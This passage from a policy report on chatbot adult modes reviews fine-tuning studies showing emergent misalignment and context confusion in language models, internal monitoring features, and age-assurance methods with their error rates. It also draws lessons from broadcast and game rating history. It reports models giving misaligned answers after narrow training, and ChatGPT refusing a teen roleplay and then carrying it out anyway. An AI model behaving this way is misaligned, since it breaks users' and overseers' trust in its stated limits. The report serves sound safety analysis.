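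Some training choices seem to reduce the leakage. When GPT-4.1 was trained on wrong trivia answers it had written itself, it misbehaved under the training prompt 11.6 percent of the time, compared with 21.6 percent when another model had written the answers, and it no longer misbehaved under prompts that were merely similar. In a test on DeepSeek-V3.1, including the written reasoning behind each answer also seemed to reduce leakage. Dubiński and colleagues used small fine-tuning runs and did not test reinforcement learning, which companies rely on heavily, so rates in a real product could be quite different.

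### When good behavior turns up in the wrong place

A company may not avoid these problems by training only on examples that are proper in their context, such as consensual scenes between invented adults. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) found that proper examples can also cause trouble. They fine-tuned four small models on answers that were right where they appeared, then asked about situations where the same behavior would be wrong. For example, advice to choose animals by sex is normal in livestock breeding, but a model that applies the same advice to hiring will discriminate.

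Each of the three subjects had 1,000 training examples and 1,000 test questions. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers before and after training.

| Test questions | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality, after training on animal breeding | 0.6 → 34.4 | 1.6 → 29.2 | 3.0 → 43.6 | 3.4 → 51.1 |
| Privacy, after training on sharing research data | 1.0 → 11.9 | 0.2 → 15.3 | 2.4 → 31.2 | 2.2 → 28.2 |
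| Physical safety, after training on descriptions of risky acts | 6.9 → 18.3 | 6.3 → 17.0 | 25.8 → 31.4 | 20.9 → 27.2 |

The effect stayed mostly within the matching subject, unlike emergent misalignment. On the questions from the insecure-code experiment, none of the retrained models gave misaligned answers more than 2 percent of the time, so a company relying on those questions would have seen almost no sign of the effect.

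Bakman and colleagues traced the problem to the models' similar internal representations of questions about research data and questions about app users' data. Training that changed the response to one kind of question also changed the response to the other. Rewording the test questions reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

The test questions were built to resemble the training examples, which makes the rates higher than everyday use would produce. But real requests to the default assistant can also closely resemble scenes from a permissive mode. In a romance, a character may win over someone who has said no, and readers enjoy it as fiction. The same plot would be terrible advice for a user asking how to respond to a real person who has said no. A companion may be right to play along with a jealous quarrel that the user set up, but someone describing a jealous partner at home needs a different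 response. Whether training on romance would make the default assistant confuse these cases is untested, but such mistakes are more plausible than the model starting to call for humanity's enslavement.

The remedy has to be equally specific. Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples didn't reliably help with the privacy questions, while about 50 good answers to privacy questions brought the models back to roughly their original rates. Showing the model a few good examples in the prompt also worked well in most cases. For an adult mode, the equivalent would be training on romantic fiction together with sound answers to real questions about consent, jealousy and breakups. The difficulty is anticipating all the related topics that the training might affect.

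### How much of this is unfamiliarity

Gupta and colleagues object more broadly that studies of emergent misalignment often attribute to a persona what may have a more ordinary cause. They argue that any training on unfamiliar data can erode a model's earlier safety training or its general ability, and that some of the resulting answers will look malicious. They treat the 5.88 and 4.52 percent from their own experiments as a baseline for harmless but unusual data. Another study found 4.01 percent after training on deliberately insecure code, so on these numbers the insecure code had no more effect than the harmless data.

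They also rescored one set of replies with different AI judges and cutoffs, and the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent. Differences of a few points between studies may therefore reflect the scoring. The bias that the profanity researcher found also suggests that scoring affects the results, and it is worst for the styles that a permissive mode would use.

The existing controls don't fully resolve the objection. Training on popular tastes caused less misalignment than training on unpopular ones, but popular tastes are also more familiar. In the original excrement experiment, the model initially assigned much lower probability to the training answers than to the control answers, so training had to change it more. Gupta and colleagues accept that their results can't distinguish a persona from general erosion.

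Unfamiliarity probably doesn't explain the whole effect, though. Wang and colleagues produced misalignment by strengthening a single feature, without any new training. General erosion also doesn't explain why Bakman and colleagues' models got worse mainly on the matching subject, or why models trained on poisonous fish recipes misbehaved only when the sea was mentioned. Most likely, several causes contribute, by amounts that vary between datasets.

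If the default assistant's answers get worse, the cause hardly matters to users, but the developer needs to know it to choose a remedy. If unfamiliarity is the main problem, any strong new style carries some risk, even a wholesome one, and the developer should change the model less or mix in more ordinary data. If the persona is the main problem, the developer should look more closely at what kind of person the training examples suggest.

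There may not be a single persona to look for. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that different bad datasets lead to the same internal representation of misalignment. But megasilverfist, mostly using one training run per dataset, found that profanity moved a model in a different direction from other datasets, and Bakman and colleagues found nearly unrelated directions for their three subjects. An alarm based on OpenAI's toxic persona feature could be useful, because that feature became more active when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, before ordinary tests detected a problem. It might still miss a model that had become crude or careless about consent.

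### What a developer would need to compare

A developer adding a trained mode would need to compare the default assistant's behavior before the training with its behavior afterward, with the mode off. That comparison alone can't separate the effect of the mode's content from that of further training, so the developer also needs a control. This would be a copy of the original model given the same amount of training on harmless data that is equally hard for it to predict, such as recipes in archaic verse. If the copy trained on erotica does worse than the copy trained on verse, the content is probably the cause. The developer should train each version several times, given how much the results varied in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments.

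The choice of test questions matters as much as the choice of models. The developer should start with the eight standard questions and also test the default assistant's protective conduct. It should then repeat the tests with cues from the mode's training data, for instance after the user has asked for help with a love scene, and add real-life questions that resemble the mode's fiction. If the assistant can carry out tasks on a computer, the tests should cover those too. Dubiński and colleagues cite a study of a realistic training setup in which safety training removed misalignment from chats but left up to 70 percent of it in some tests of such tasks.

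People should grade a sample of the replies without knowing which model wrote them, to check that the AI judge isn't just penalizing bad language. The test also needs a large number of replies. If a model gives no bad answers in *n* independent tries, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95 percent confidence). A model with no failures in 800 replies, or 100 for each of the eight standard questions, could therefore still have a failure rate of nearly 0.4 percent. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 replies with no failures, and the developer would need that many for each kind of cue it wanted to test.

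A company that runs the permissive mode on a separate model can skip most of these tests for its default assistant. It would still have to test whether the adult model protects its users, who may be more likely than the default assistant's users to need protection.

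## Keeping minors out of an adult mode

Running erotica on a separate model protects the default assistant, but it doesn't establish whether the people using the erotic one are adults. Companies need age assurance for that, which means any method of determining whether a user is old enough. Age verification checks age against a document or record, while age estimation infers it from a face or from behavior. Companies call the behavioral version age prediction. All of these methods make mistakes, and the ones that are harder to fool usually require users to reveal more about themselves.

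### Asking users and watching them

The cheapest method is self-declaration, in which the user types in a birth date and the company accepts it without proof. Nearly all the errors are children passing as adults, since few adults claim to be children. In the summer of 2026, Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families, opened ChatGPT accounts under various ages. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), from the nonprofit's research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, reports that ChatGPT asked for an age each time but never for proof. Self-declaration still has some value, because it reveals only a birth date and keeps out minors who give their real age.

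OpenAI added age prediction to identify minors. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced the rollout on January 20 and listed the signals the system uses: how long an account has existed, what times of day the person is active, how their use changes over time and what age they gave. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a help page, also lists the general topics they discuss. The system classifies each user as under 18 or adult, and the classification can change as it processes more data. An account that has been in the adult version for a year can move to the teen version overnight, and its owner then gets an email and an invitation to verify their age.

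The only public error rate comes from the Wall Street Journal, which reported that OpenAI's system classed 12 percent of minors as adults. That figure may be out of date, and it's unclear whether it covers all minors or only those who hadn't admitted their age. If it covers only the second group, the error rate for all minors would be lower. According to Engadget, OpenAI told the Journal that its system performs to industry standards and that no such system will ever be foolproof. The rate at which it mistakes adults for minors is not public.

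Age prediction raises privacy concerns even though it requires no uploads, because the company has to analyze the habits and conversation topics of all users, including adults. An adult who objects can stop the predictions by verifying their age with Persona, an outside company that OpenAI uses, if the option is available on their account. Verification requires a selfie or an identity document.

### Faces, documents and cards

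Facial age estimation takes a photo or short video and returns an estimated age, or the probability that the person is above some age. It is the most common method on European porn sites. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari, June 2026) found it on 60 of the 69 sites that checked the ages of British visitors, and only 14 offered a document check.

Facial estimation also has the best public measurements, because the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests software that companies submit. Since software can't reliably tell 17 from 18, a service usually sets its threshold well above the legal age. Regula, a seller of identity checks, explains that with a threshold of 25, anyone who appears to be at least 25 gets in, and everyone else goes to a second check. A false positive is a minor whom the software takes for 25 or older. In NIST's first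 round, in 2024, false positive rates ranged from 4.7 to 35.3 percent, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST*. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that by May 15, 2026, the lowest rate had fallen to 1.7 percent, plus or minus about one percentage point.

That is a real improvement, though a site's own software may be much worse than the best. Some of NIST's results also come from visa photographs, in which people usually aren't trying to look older. Setting the bar at 25 helps keep the false positive rate low but burdens young adults, because even perfectly accurate software would send every 18- to 24-year-old to the second check.

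Liu and Scheffler (2026) write in *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* that accuracy also varies with sex, region of birth and image quality. They add that people with facial paralysis or other atypical features may fail more often, and that some disabled users will struggle to hold the required pose. The image is biometric data, which is sensitive even if the company promises to delete it.

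For a document check, the user photographs a passport or driver's license and often takes a selfie to show that the document is theirs. The service reads the birth date and looks for signs of forgery. Many American licenses lack the optional digital signature that would let a computer confirm that the state issued them, so services rely on visual checks and sometimes on human reviewers, who can miss a good fake. There seems to be no public error rate comparable to NIST's.

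A license also exposes more than an age, including a name, an address and a license number. OpenAI's arrangement with Persona limits this somewhat. Users may cover the ID number, Persona deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI receives a birth date or an age estimate but never the document. Persona still holds images that would be valuable to a thief for up to a week, though. Lavermicocca and colleagues note that a 2025 breach at a vendor for the chat service Discord exposed images of government IDs.

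Payment data is weaker evidence of age than a passport but less intrusive. The user enters a credit card, the service runs a small transaction, and a successful charge suggests that the user is an adult. Of the 69 sites with British checks, 28 accepted this method. The charge confirms that the card works but not who entered the number, and no one has measured how often minors pass. The charge also creates a financial record of the visit. A bank could provide stronger evidence by confirming that a customer is over 18, since it already has the birth date, but it may then learn what the confirmation was for.

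Other indirect evidence can be very unreliable. Three providers in the European study judged age from the history of an email address, and none verified the researchers' own genuine addresses.

The last option is to leave the check to the phone or the app store. A parent or the device's owner establishes an age once, and each app receives only an age bracket. This would spare people from proving their age to every chatbot separately. However, the bracket can't be more accurate than the original check. If someone just typed in a birth date while setting up the phone, the app is still relying on self-declaration. The bracket can also be wrong for whoever is using a shared device, such as a family tablet with one age setting and several users.

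### Proving age without giving a name

A website needs to know one thing about its visitor, and a driver's license carries a dozen. Several designs try to close that gap.

The simplest method relies on a trusted go-between. The user stores a digital ID in an app, such as a state government's, and the app sends the website a signed statement containing only what the user agrees to share. Liu and Scheffler call the go-between a notary. The website receives very little information about the user, but it has to trust the notary's statement, and the user has to trust the notary with the full ID.

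A zero-knowledge proof removes the need for that trust. Suppose a state has issued a woman a cryptographically signed digital license. On December 5, 2026, her phone can compute a proof of the statement "I hold a license with this state's valid signature, and its birth date is no later than December 5, 2008." The website checks the proof against the state's public key. The proof reveals nothing about her except that the statement is true, so even her birthday stays private. Google Wallet has implemented this kind of proof.

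The mathematics is sound, but the method excludes anyone without a compatible phone or a digital ID, so a service would still need another way to check their age. It is also hard to make a proof both anonymous and impossible to lend, because a service that can't link two proofs to the same person has trouble noticing when a whole classroom uses one license. Tying the proof to a device or a fingerprint helps, but Lavermicocca and colleagues note that it can make users identifiable again.

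French and Italian regulators have asked for a related property, "double anonymity." The website doesn't learn who the visitor is, and the company checking the age doesn't learn which site the visitor wants to enter. Among the sites that checked age, 40 of 69 in Britain and 29 of 38 in France offered at least one method described as doubly anonymous. Visitors have to take this on trust, because they can't see what the website and the age-checking company exchange.

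Anonymous proof of age would protect a chatbot's users less than it protects visitors to a porn site. People can watch a video without an account, but a chatbot company may already have a user's email address, payment details and a year of conversations. Anonymous proof would keep her license out of the company's files and keep the age checker from learning about her interest in erotica, but her conversations would be as identifiable as before.

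### Two errors and one threshold

Any of these systems can admit a minor or turn away an adult. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users, 10 percent of them minors, and its age prediction classifies 12 percent of the minors as adults and 5 percent of the adults as minors. It would misclassify 120,000 minors and 450,000 adults. The 12 percent figure comes from reporting on OpenAI, and the other percentages and the number of users are assumptions.

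The system then admits 120,000 of the million minors to the adult mode and places the other 880,000 in the teen version, along with 450,000 of the 9 million adults. About a third of the 1.33 million people in the teen version are adults, even though the system classifies 95 percent of adults correctly. Adults outnumber minors nine to one, so even a 5 percent error rate misplaces many of them.

Age prediction typically gives each account a score for how likely its owner is to be a minor, and the company decides how high the score must be before it treats the owner as one. Lowering that threshold catches more minors but also wrongly flags more adults as minors. The table compares the example with a stricter setting, whose error rates are also invented.

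| | Original setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Minors passed as adults | 12% | 4% |
| Adults flagged as minors | 5% | 15% |
| Minors admitted | 120,000 | 40,000 |
| Adults flagged | 450,000 | 1,350,000 |
| Adults as a share of everyone flagged | 34% | 58% |

The stricter setting keeps out another 80,000 minors and flags another 900,000 adults, or about 11 adults per minor. Whether it is the better setting depends on what happens to each group. An adult who loses access to erotica until she shows an ID has a fairly small complaint, but she has a bigger one if the flag also makes her ordinary assistant treat her like a 15-year-old.

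The company could use a different threshold for each purpose, keeping a user whose age is uncertain in the ordinary adult version but requiring proof of age to open the adult mode.

OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) puts teen safety ahead of privacy and freedom when they conflict. This fits the company's policy of giving users the teen version when it is unsure of their age. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* later described complaints from adults who were stuck in the teen version and thought verifying their age would invade their privacy.

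The two errors also differ in how likely anyone is to fix them. An adult in the teen version notices the refusals and has a reason to verify their age, while a 16-year-old in the adult version has a reason not to report the mistake. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* explains that a minor wrongly moved to the adult version can select "I'm under 18" and start a check, but that a parent can't complete it on the child's behalf. So a company that looks at complaints will learn much more about the misclassified adults than about the misclassified minors.

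### Minors who go looking for the mode

The 12 percent error rate is an average over minors in general, including those who would never open an adult mode. The rate is probably higher among minors who want to use the mode, which is the group that matters here. They are likely to be older on average, so their habits look more adult, and they have more reason to have lied about their birth date.

Suppose 300,000 of the million minors in the example would open the mode if they could, and the system mistakes 25 percent of them, or 75,000, for adults. If it makes the same mistake with only 6.4 percent of the other 700,000, its overall error rate for minors is still 12 percent, so the company couldn't detect the problem from that rate alone. Suppose also that a tenth of the 8.55 million correctly classified adults want the mode. Minors then make up 8 percent of the people who open it, or about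 one in 12, though they are only 1.4 percent of all the accounts the system treats as adult. These numbers are guesses, and the real ones could be better or worse. A company could find out by checking the ages of a random sample of people who try to opt in.

A second check at the moment of opting in would considerably reduce the number of minors who get in. The 75,000 minors and 855,000 adults opting in would have to pass, say, a face scan set to pass anyone who looks 25 or older, with a document check for anyone who looks younger. If the two steps together passed 2 percent of the minors, 1,500 would get in. That rate is probably optimistic, since a teenager who behaves enough like an adult to pass the first check may also look like one, and some will try to cheat. At 10 percent, 7,500 would get in. The other 7.7 million adults would not have to take the second check.

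OpenAI seems to have planned a separate age check of this kind. Before OpenAI shelved the adult mode, ChatGPT's app code referred to a "Citron Mode" with age verification for users 18 and over, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. *OpenAI rolls out age checks ahead of ChatGPT adult mode* (Salivio, 2026) described accurate age prediction as a condition of the launch. Accurate prediction would still matter with a separate check, because it determines how many minors reach that check.

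A check that exists only for the adult mode creates an additional privacy problem, because taking it effectively tells the checker that you want erotica. The company can avoid this by letting people verify for other reasons too. People can take Persona's current check just to get out of the teen version or stop the predictions, so a record of it reveals little.

The person who passed an age check may also not be the one using the account a month later. Liu and Scheffler distinguish checks tied to a device or account from those tied to a person. Most services remember that an account has passed, which is convenient, but they then treat a child who picks up a parent's unlocked laptop as an adult. Repeating the check more often fixes this but is less convenient. A Tennessee law on sites with material harmful to minors requires visitors to match their face to an ID and to repeat the check after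 60 minutes, which Liu and Scheffler consider a needless burden. A lighter option for a chatbot would be to have the phone check its owner's face or fingerprint whenever someone opens the adult mode, which can be done without sending the company any new data.

OpenAI's promise to stop age prediction for verified users would be a mistake in an adult mode. If a verified account starts getting requests for help with eighth-grade homework every afternoon, a child may be using it, and the company should at least close the adult mode until the user passes the age check again.

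### ChatGPT's teen version and its tests

The version for teenagers is the other part of the safeguard, because it determines what happens to the minors the system identifies. Constantin reported that ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched in August 2026, applies to anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 and anyone the system predicts is under 18. It consists of settings and filters on the ordinary product that reduce sexual, romantic and violent roleplay, along with some other content. Teenagers can't turn off the main filter.

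On launch day, Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, asked how well OpenAI could detect teenagers who were logged out or had given a false age. Their colleagues at Common Sense Media tested the false-age case in September. The testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and, posing as young adolescents, sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats over seven days. They wrote about locker combinations, middle-school homework and needing a ride from their parents, both during and after school hours. No account moved to the teen version, even when testers said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the stated age in its replies, but OpenAI did not ask for proof of age.

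This test can't give an error rate because it used only a handful of accounts, adults played the children, and a system that considers how long an account has existed may need more than a week. The failure to react to a stated age is harder to excuse. OpenAI might reasonably not want to reclassify an account over one sentence, which could be a joke or a line from a story. But asking for verification was an obvious alternative, and it should be the minimum when an adult mode is switched on. The replies could also mislead a parent, who might see ChatGPT addressing a 13-year-old and assume that the protections were on.

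The rest of the assessment covers accounts that the system had correctly placed in the teen version, so its findings are about the safeguards rather than mistakes about users' ages. The safeguard most relevant to an adult mode is the one against romantic or sexual roleplay, and Common Sense Media reports that ChatGPT refused every explicit request for it, both before and after the launch. ChatGPT was less reliable when the romance was only implied. For example, when asked "Are you cheating on me?", it answered as the user's partner. It also said it wouldn't act out a scene with a gun, and then acted it out.

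Other safeguards did worse. On 201 prompts that psychiatrists had judged to call for pointing the teenager to help, the share of replies that named a crisis hotline fell from 33 percent before the launch to 23 percent after it, though the share that brought in a trusted adult rose from 87 to 94 percent. The testers ran the two rounds weeks apart, so a change in the underlying model could explain some of the difference. Explicit discussions of suicide, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account triggered no alerts to the parents. Common Sense Media rated the product an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18.

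OpenAI said the findings were inaccurate because most of the testing may have taken place before the parental controls were fully active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). It told the testers that accounts have to be linked for about three hours before alerts work. Common Sense Media replied that some of its accounts had been linked for longer, and kept its conclusion. OpenAI's objection is fair for the alerts, but it doesn't apply to the test of accounts registered as adults, which had no parental controls to activate. ABC News also noted that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI, which if anything would give it a reason to be lenient.

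The test of the 19-year-old accounts matters most for an adult mode. A weak parental alert is a serious fault in a teen product, but fixing it wouldn't keep minors out of the erotica.

### Whether an imperfect gate is worth having

The porn industry has more experience with age checks than AI companies do, and its record is poor. Lavermicocca and colleagues visited 154 popular porn sites from four countries that legally require age checks. They found checks on 69 of the sites when visiting from Britain, 38 from France, 7 from Germany and 4 from Italy. They also found weaknesses in every facial estimation service and half of the document services they tested. They conclude that many of these systems are better at demonstrating compliance than at protecting minors, while still collecting sensitive data from adults.

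Defenders of age checks can answer that this sets the wrong standard. A check can be worthwhile if it stops a curious 12-year-old, even if a determined and technically skilled 17-year-old gets past it, and regulators may mainly want to reduce that kind of casual access. Lavermicocca and colleagues acknowledge the point but reply that weak checks still reduce every adult's privacy, so the protection has to be worth that loss.

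The defenders seem right that an age check can do a lot of good even if some minors get past it. In the worked example it keeps out 880,000 minors, and Common Sense Media's tests suggest that ChatGPT's teen version does refuse explicit roleplay. But there is little direct evidence of how much age checks reduce minors' exposure. The European study counted checks and tested their strength, but it didn't measure how many children still reached the sites. A child turned away from one site could also go to another, and the study found no check on 147 of the 154 sites when they were visited from Germany.

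The defense also fits an adult mode less well than it fits a porn site. A child can land on a porn site through a stray link, and even a weak age check prevents that. But if users have to find an adult mode in the settings and turn it on, nobody gets there by accident, so the age check has to deal with minors who want to get in. Many of them will be only mildly curious and will give up when the app asks for a face scan, which is a good reason to require one. The checks in the European study performed worst against those who don't give up.

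How often a company can tolerate minors getting past its age check also depends on what the adult mode offers. If a minor gets access to a sexual companion that remembers its user, the conversations can continue every night for months, and a check that runs only once will never catch the error.

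## What broadcast and game ratings can and cannot teach

An age gate works only if someone has decided what belongs behind it. Television and game companies have made that decision for decades and applied it through fixed hours, PINs, blocking devices and age labels. Their experience is useful for adult modes, but most of it comes from media that is finished before the audience sees it.

### Fixed hours and PINs

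British television restricts material mainly by time of day. Ofcom's *Section one* (2021), the part of the British broadcasting code that protects under-18s, sets a "watershed" at 9 p.m. From 5:30 a.m. until then, channels should generally not show material unsuitable for children, defined as under-15s. The shift to more adult material at 9 p.m. must not be too abrupt, and the strongest material should air later in the evening.

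A PIN can replace limits on when a programme can be shown. A channel may show an 18-rated film at noon if nobody can watch it without entering a PIN. Viewers must not be able to remove this PIN. A voluntary PIN does not qualify because users can switch it off, as Ofcom explains in a separate review.

Channels may show programs whose main purpose is sexual arousal only behind a PIN, between 10 p.m. and 5:30 a.m., and on premium subscription, pay-per-view or night services. They must also make sure that the subscriber is an adult. Material as explicit as films the British film board rates R18 may not air at all. A sex scene in an ordinary drama only has to air after the watershed and make sense in context.

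Ofcom's distinction by purpose would be useful for chatbots. A love scene that a novelist writes with help from an ordinary assistant is roughly comparable to the drama, while a persona built for arousal resembles the late-night channel. But Ofcom can judge a program's purpose by watching it, while a chatbot company would have to infer the purpose from a conversation that may begin as work on a novel and change purpose partway through.

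The PIN, like an age check tied to an account, doesn't show who is using it. British rules partly make up for this by requiring pay-per-view services to list on the bill what the household watched and when, which might help a parent catch a child. A similar record of chatbot use could expose one partner's sexual conversations to the other, so a company would do better to recheck who is using the mode.

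American broadcasting rules also depend on the time of day, because of a complaint about a comedy broadcast. At about 2 p.m. on October 30, 1973, a New York radio station aired George Carlin's "Filthy Words," a 12-minute monologue about words that nobody could say on the air. A man who had heard it while driving with his young son complained to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasters. The FCC imposed no penalty, but it ruled the broadcast indecent and put the ruling in the station's file. The Supreme Court upheld the FCC by five votes to four in *FCC v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978).

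In the opinion, which Justia reproduces, Justice John Paul Stevens gave two main reasons for allowing more regulation of broadcasting than of print. Broadcasts enter the home, where people constantly tune in and out, so a warning at the start can't fully protect them. Broadcasts also reach children too young to read.

The Constitution protects indecent material, so the FCC can't ban it outright and instead restricts the hours when it can air. The FCC's *Broadcast Indecency* (1995) set the current rule, which keeps such material off the air from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. According to the University of Oregon's *ACT v. FCC*, Congress had wanted most stations to wait until midnight but would have let public stations that went off the air by then start earlier. An appeals court told the FCC to use the same hours for all stations. Obscene material, a narrower category that the Constitution doesn't protect,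 is illegal at any hour, according to the FCC's consumer guide.

Stevens's reasons don't fit an adult mode that users have to turn on, since nobody encounters it by accident. He also stressed that the case did not involve "a two-way radio conversation between a cab driver and a dispatcher," which is closer to what a chatbot offers. His reasoning applies better to a default mode that turns sexual uninvited, which some Replika and Character.AI users complained about. A chatbot that talks aloud can also reach a child who can't read.

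Limiting an adult mode to late evening would probably add little protection. A broadcaster sends the same signal to every home, so it uses the time of day as a rough guess at who is listening. A chatbot company can check each account directly. Late evening may also be when a teenager is most likely to be alone with a phone.

### Blocking at the household's request

In 1996 Congress tried to give parents more direct control through the Telecommunications Act, which led to the V-chip, a device in the television set that reads a program's rating from the signal and blocks whatever the parent has ruled out. Every American set of 13 inches or more built since January 2000 has one. The industry wrote the ratings, which run from TV-Y for all children to TV-MA for mature audiences, and added letters for content such as violence (V) and suggestive dialogue (D). Parents can combine the two, for example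 by blocking TV-14 shows with violence while allowing TV-14 shows with suggestive dialogue (Motion Picture Association, National Association of Broadcasters and NCTA, *Joint Comments*, 2026).

Networks rate their own programs, and only after an episode is finished. An oversight board made up mostly of industry members has run random spot checks since 2020, which have led to about two changes a year. That suggests networks apply the standards consistently, though the evidence is hard to judge without knowing how many programs the board checked. Parents may also disagree with the standards, even if networks apply them consistently. In April 2026, the FCC (2026) asked the public whether the ratings had become too lenient and whether the board was balanced enough. The FCC counted 16 board members, 12 of which were media companies or trade associations that those companies fund.

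In a 2024 survey for the board, 40 percent of parents used a V-chip or their cable or satellite provider's controls, up from 26 percent in 2020. Most parents used neither, although nearly every television had a V-chip.

The same Act led to a Supreme Court case about whether parents could be left to keep sexual programming from their children. Cable operators scrambled sex channels for people who hadn't paid, but some picture or sound often got through. Section 505 of the Act required operators to block these channels completely or show them only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Most chose the restricted hours because better scrambling was too expensive. Adults who paid for the channels lost them for two-thirds of the day, even in homes without children. Between 30 and 50 percent of the viewing had been before 10 p.m.

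Section 504 already let any subscriber have a channel blocked for free. During the 14 months when it was the only such rule in force, fewer than 0.5 percent of subscribers asked for a block. The government argued that voluntary blocking would not protect children whose parents were distracted or indifferent.

In *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000), the Court rejected that argument by five votes to four. In the Court's opinion, Justice Anthony Kennedy considered three explanations for the low number of requests: blocking might not work, subscribers might not have heard of it, or the stray pictures might not have bothered many people. The government needed to prove that blocking did not work, and it had not. In such a case, Kennedy wrote, "the tie goes to free expression." Since blocking at the household's request restricted less speech and might work if operators publicized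 it, the government could not limit the hours of the programming instead.

For chatbots, this reasoning favors letting each account holder decide whether to allow a mode over closing it to everyone. But *Playboy* limits only the government. A company can decline to build an adult mode without proving anything, and if it builds one, it can resolve any doubt in favor of children. The 0.5 percent figure is a good reason to do so because, whatever explains it, most households will not have a protection that parents must request. An adult mode should therefore stay off until an adult turns it on.

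### How a game gets its age rating

The Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), which the American game industry set up in 1994, rates games before release. A publisher fills in a questionnaire about the game's content and sends video footage that includes the most extreme scenes. For physical games, at least three raters then review the material independently, according to Engaged Family Gaming's *The ESRB Ratings*. The ESRB explains that a rating has three parts: an age category, content descriptors, and "interactive elements" such as in-game purchases or contact with other players. The two highest age categories are M, for ages 17 and up, and AO, for adults only.

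Games in most of Europe carry a PEGI label with an age rating of 3, 7, 12, 16 or 18. Better Internet for Kids' *Online meeting with PEGI 25th June 2026* (2026) reports that staff at a Dutch and a British agency play a game before they settle its rating. They can't do this for everything online, because PEGI now issues about 1,500 licenses a day, roughly as many as it used to issue in a year.

For downloadable games, boards in Europe, the United States, Australia and elsewhere share a questionnaire run by the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC). The developer describes the game once, and software turns the answers into a rating under each region's standards. Staff can correct a rating afterward. The system is fast because it relies on the developer's knowledge of the game. A chatbot developer knows much less about its product and could honestly but wrongly answer that its app contains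 no sexual content.

Game ratings depend mostly on stores to enforce them. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tested stores by sending in 13- to 16-year-olds without a parent to buy M-rated games. The teenagers succeeded 85 percent of the time in 2000, 42 percent in 2006 and 13 percent in results published in 2013. No federal law required stores to refuse them, so the decline is strong evidence that a voluntary system can change what sellers do. It doesn't show how many teenagers played the games anyway, perhaps on an older brother's console. Chatbot companies also have to rely on an age check because they can't see the customer as a cashier can.

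The stores' record also mattered in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling or renting violent video games to minors. The majority held that games are protected speech and that the United States has no tradition of keeping violent stories from children. It found the evidence of harm weak and noted that the industry's ratings already did much of what California wanted. In their filing, the three trade groups also quote the Court's remark that singling out one medium "raises serious doubts" about a government's motives.

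A state that tried to reserve a violent or foul-mouthed persona for adults would have to overcome *Brown*. But the Court has long allowed states to keep some sexual content from minors, and *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) made it easier for states to require age checks for it.

The *Brown* majority also rejected the argument that games are special because they are interactive, noting that readers had been choosing their own way through adventure books for decades. That comparison is weaker for a companion chatbot, because no one writes its replies in advance the way an author writes every path through an adventure book.

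### Hot Coffee

In September 2004, Rockstar Games and its parent company, Take-Two, submitted *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* to the ESRB. The disc contained an unfinished minigame in which the player controlled the main character during sex. The developers had cut it from the game but left its code on the disc, along with unused nude versions of female characters. They did not tell the ESRB about either. At the time, the board's published rules covered anything players could unlock with a cheat code but did not mention content they could reach only by modifying the game's code. The FTC's later complaint, *In the Matter of Take-Two Interactive Software, Inc., and Rockstar Games, Inc* (2006), acknowledges this gap.

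The ESRB rated the game M on September 23, with descriptors that already included "Strong Sexual Content." The PlayStation 2 version went on sale in October, and the PC and Xbox versions followed on June 7, 2005. Two days later, a programmer with no connection to the companies posted "Hot Coffee," a program that made the minigame playable on a PC. An updated version on June 11 used the nude figures to show the women undressed. Within weeks, console owners could reach the same scenes with extra hardware or software and codes.

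On July 20 the ESRB revoked the M rating. The ESRB (2005) accepted that Rockstar had made the scenes inaccessible and that the programmer had acted without the company's permission. But the explicit material was on the finished discs and the program was spreading widely, and the board concluded that these facts together had "seriously undermined" its rating.

The new AO rating raised the game's recommended age by only one year, but most retailers refused to sell the relabeled game, according to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2006). The companies had to relabel or recall their stock and offer a patch that disabled the scenes. In September they released a version without the minigame, again rated M. Take-Two put the cost at $24.5 million, GamesIndustry.biz reported.

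The House of Representatives voted 355 to 21 in favor of an FTC inquiry, according to the blog post *Take-Two/Rockstar Settle with FTC over Hot Coffee Mod*. The FTC accused Take-Two and Rockstar of deceiving buyers by advertising the game's M rating without disclosing that the discs held material the ESRB had never rated. It did not accuse them of making a game that was too explicit. Under the settlement, the companies had to tell buyers about any content relevant to a rating unless they had already disclosed it to the rating board. They also had to set up a system for reviewing everything in a game before submitting it. The settlement became final in July 2006 and included no fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Take-Two Says FTC Approves Settlement* (2006).

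The ESRB also closed the gap in its own rules. Publishers now have to disclose or remove any relevant content in the finished product, even if they never intend players to reach it.

### By default or once unlocked

If a board rated chatbots by everything a user could get them to write, nearly every capable model would be adults-only, because people keep finding ways around safeguards. The rating wouldn't help a parent tell a homework assistant from a sexual companion. A rating based only on default behavior would miss optional personas, so Grok would get the same rating with or without Ani, its flirtatious companion.

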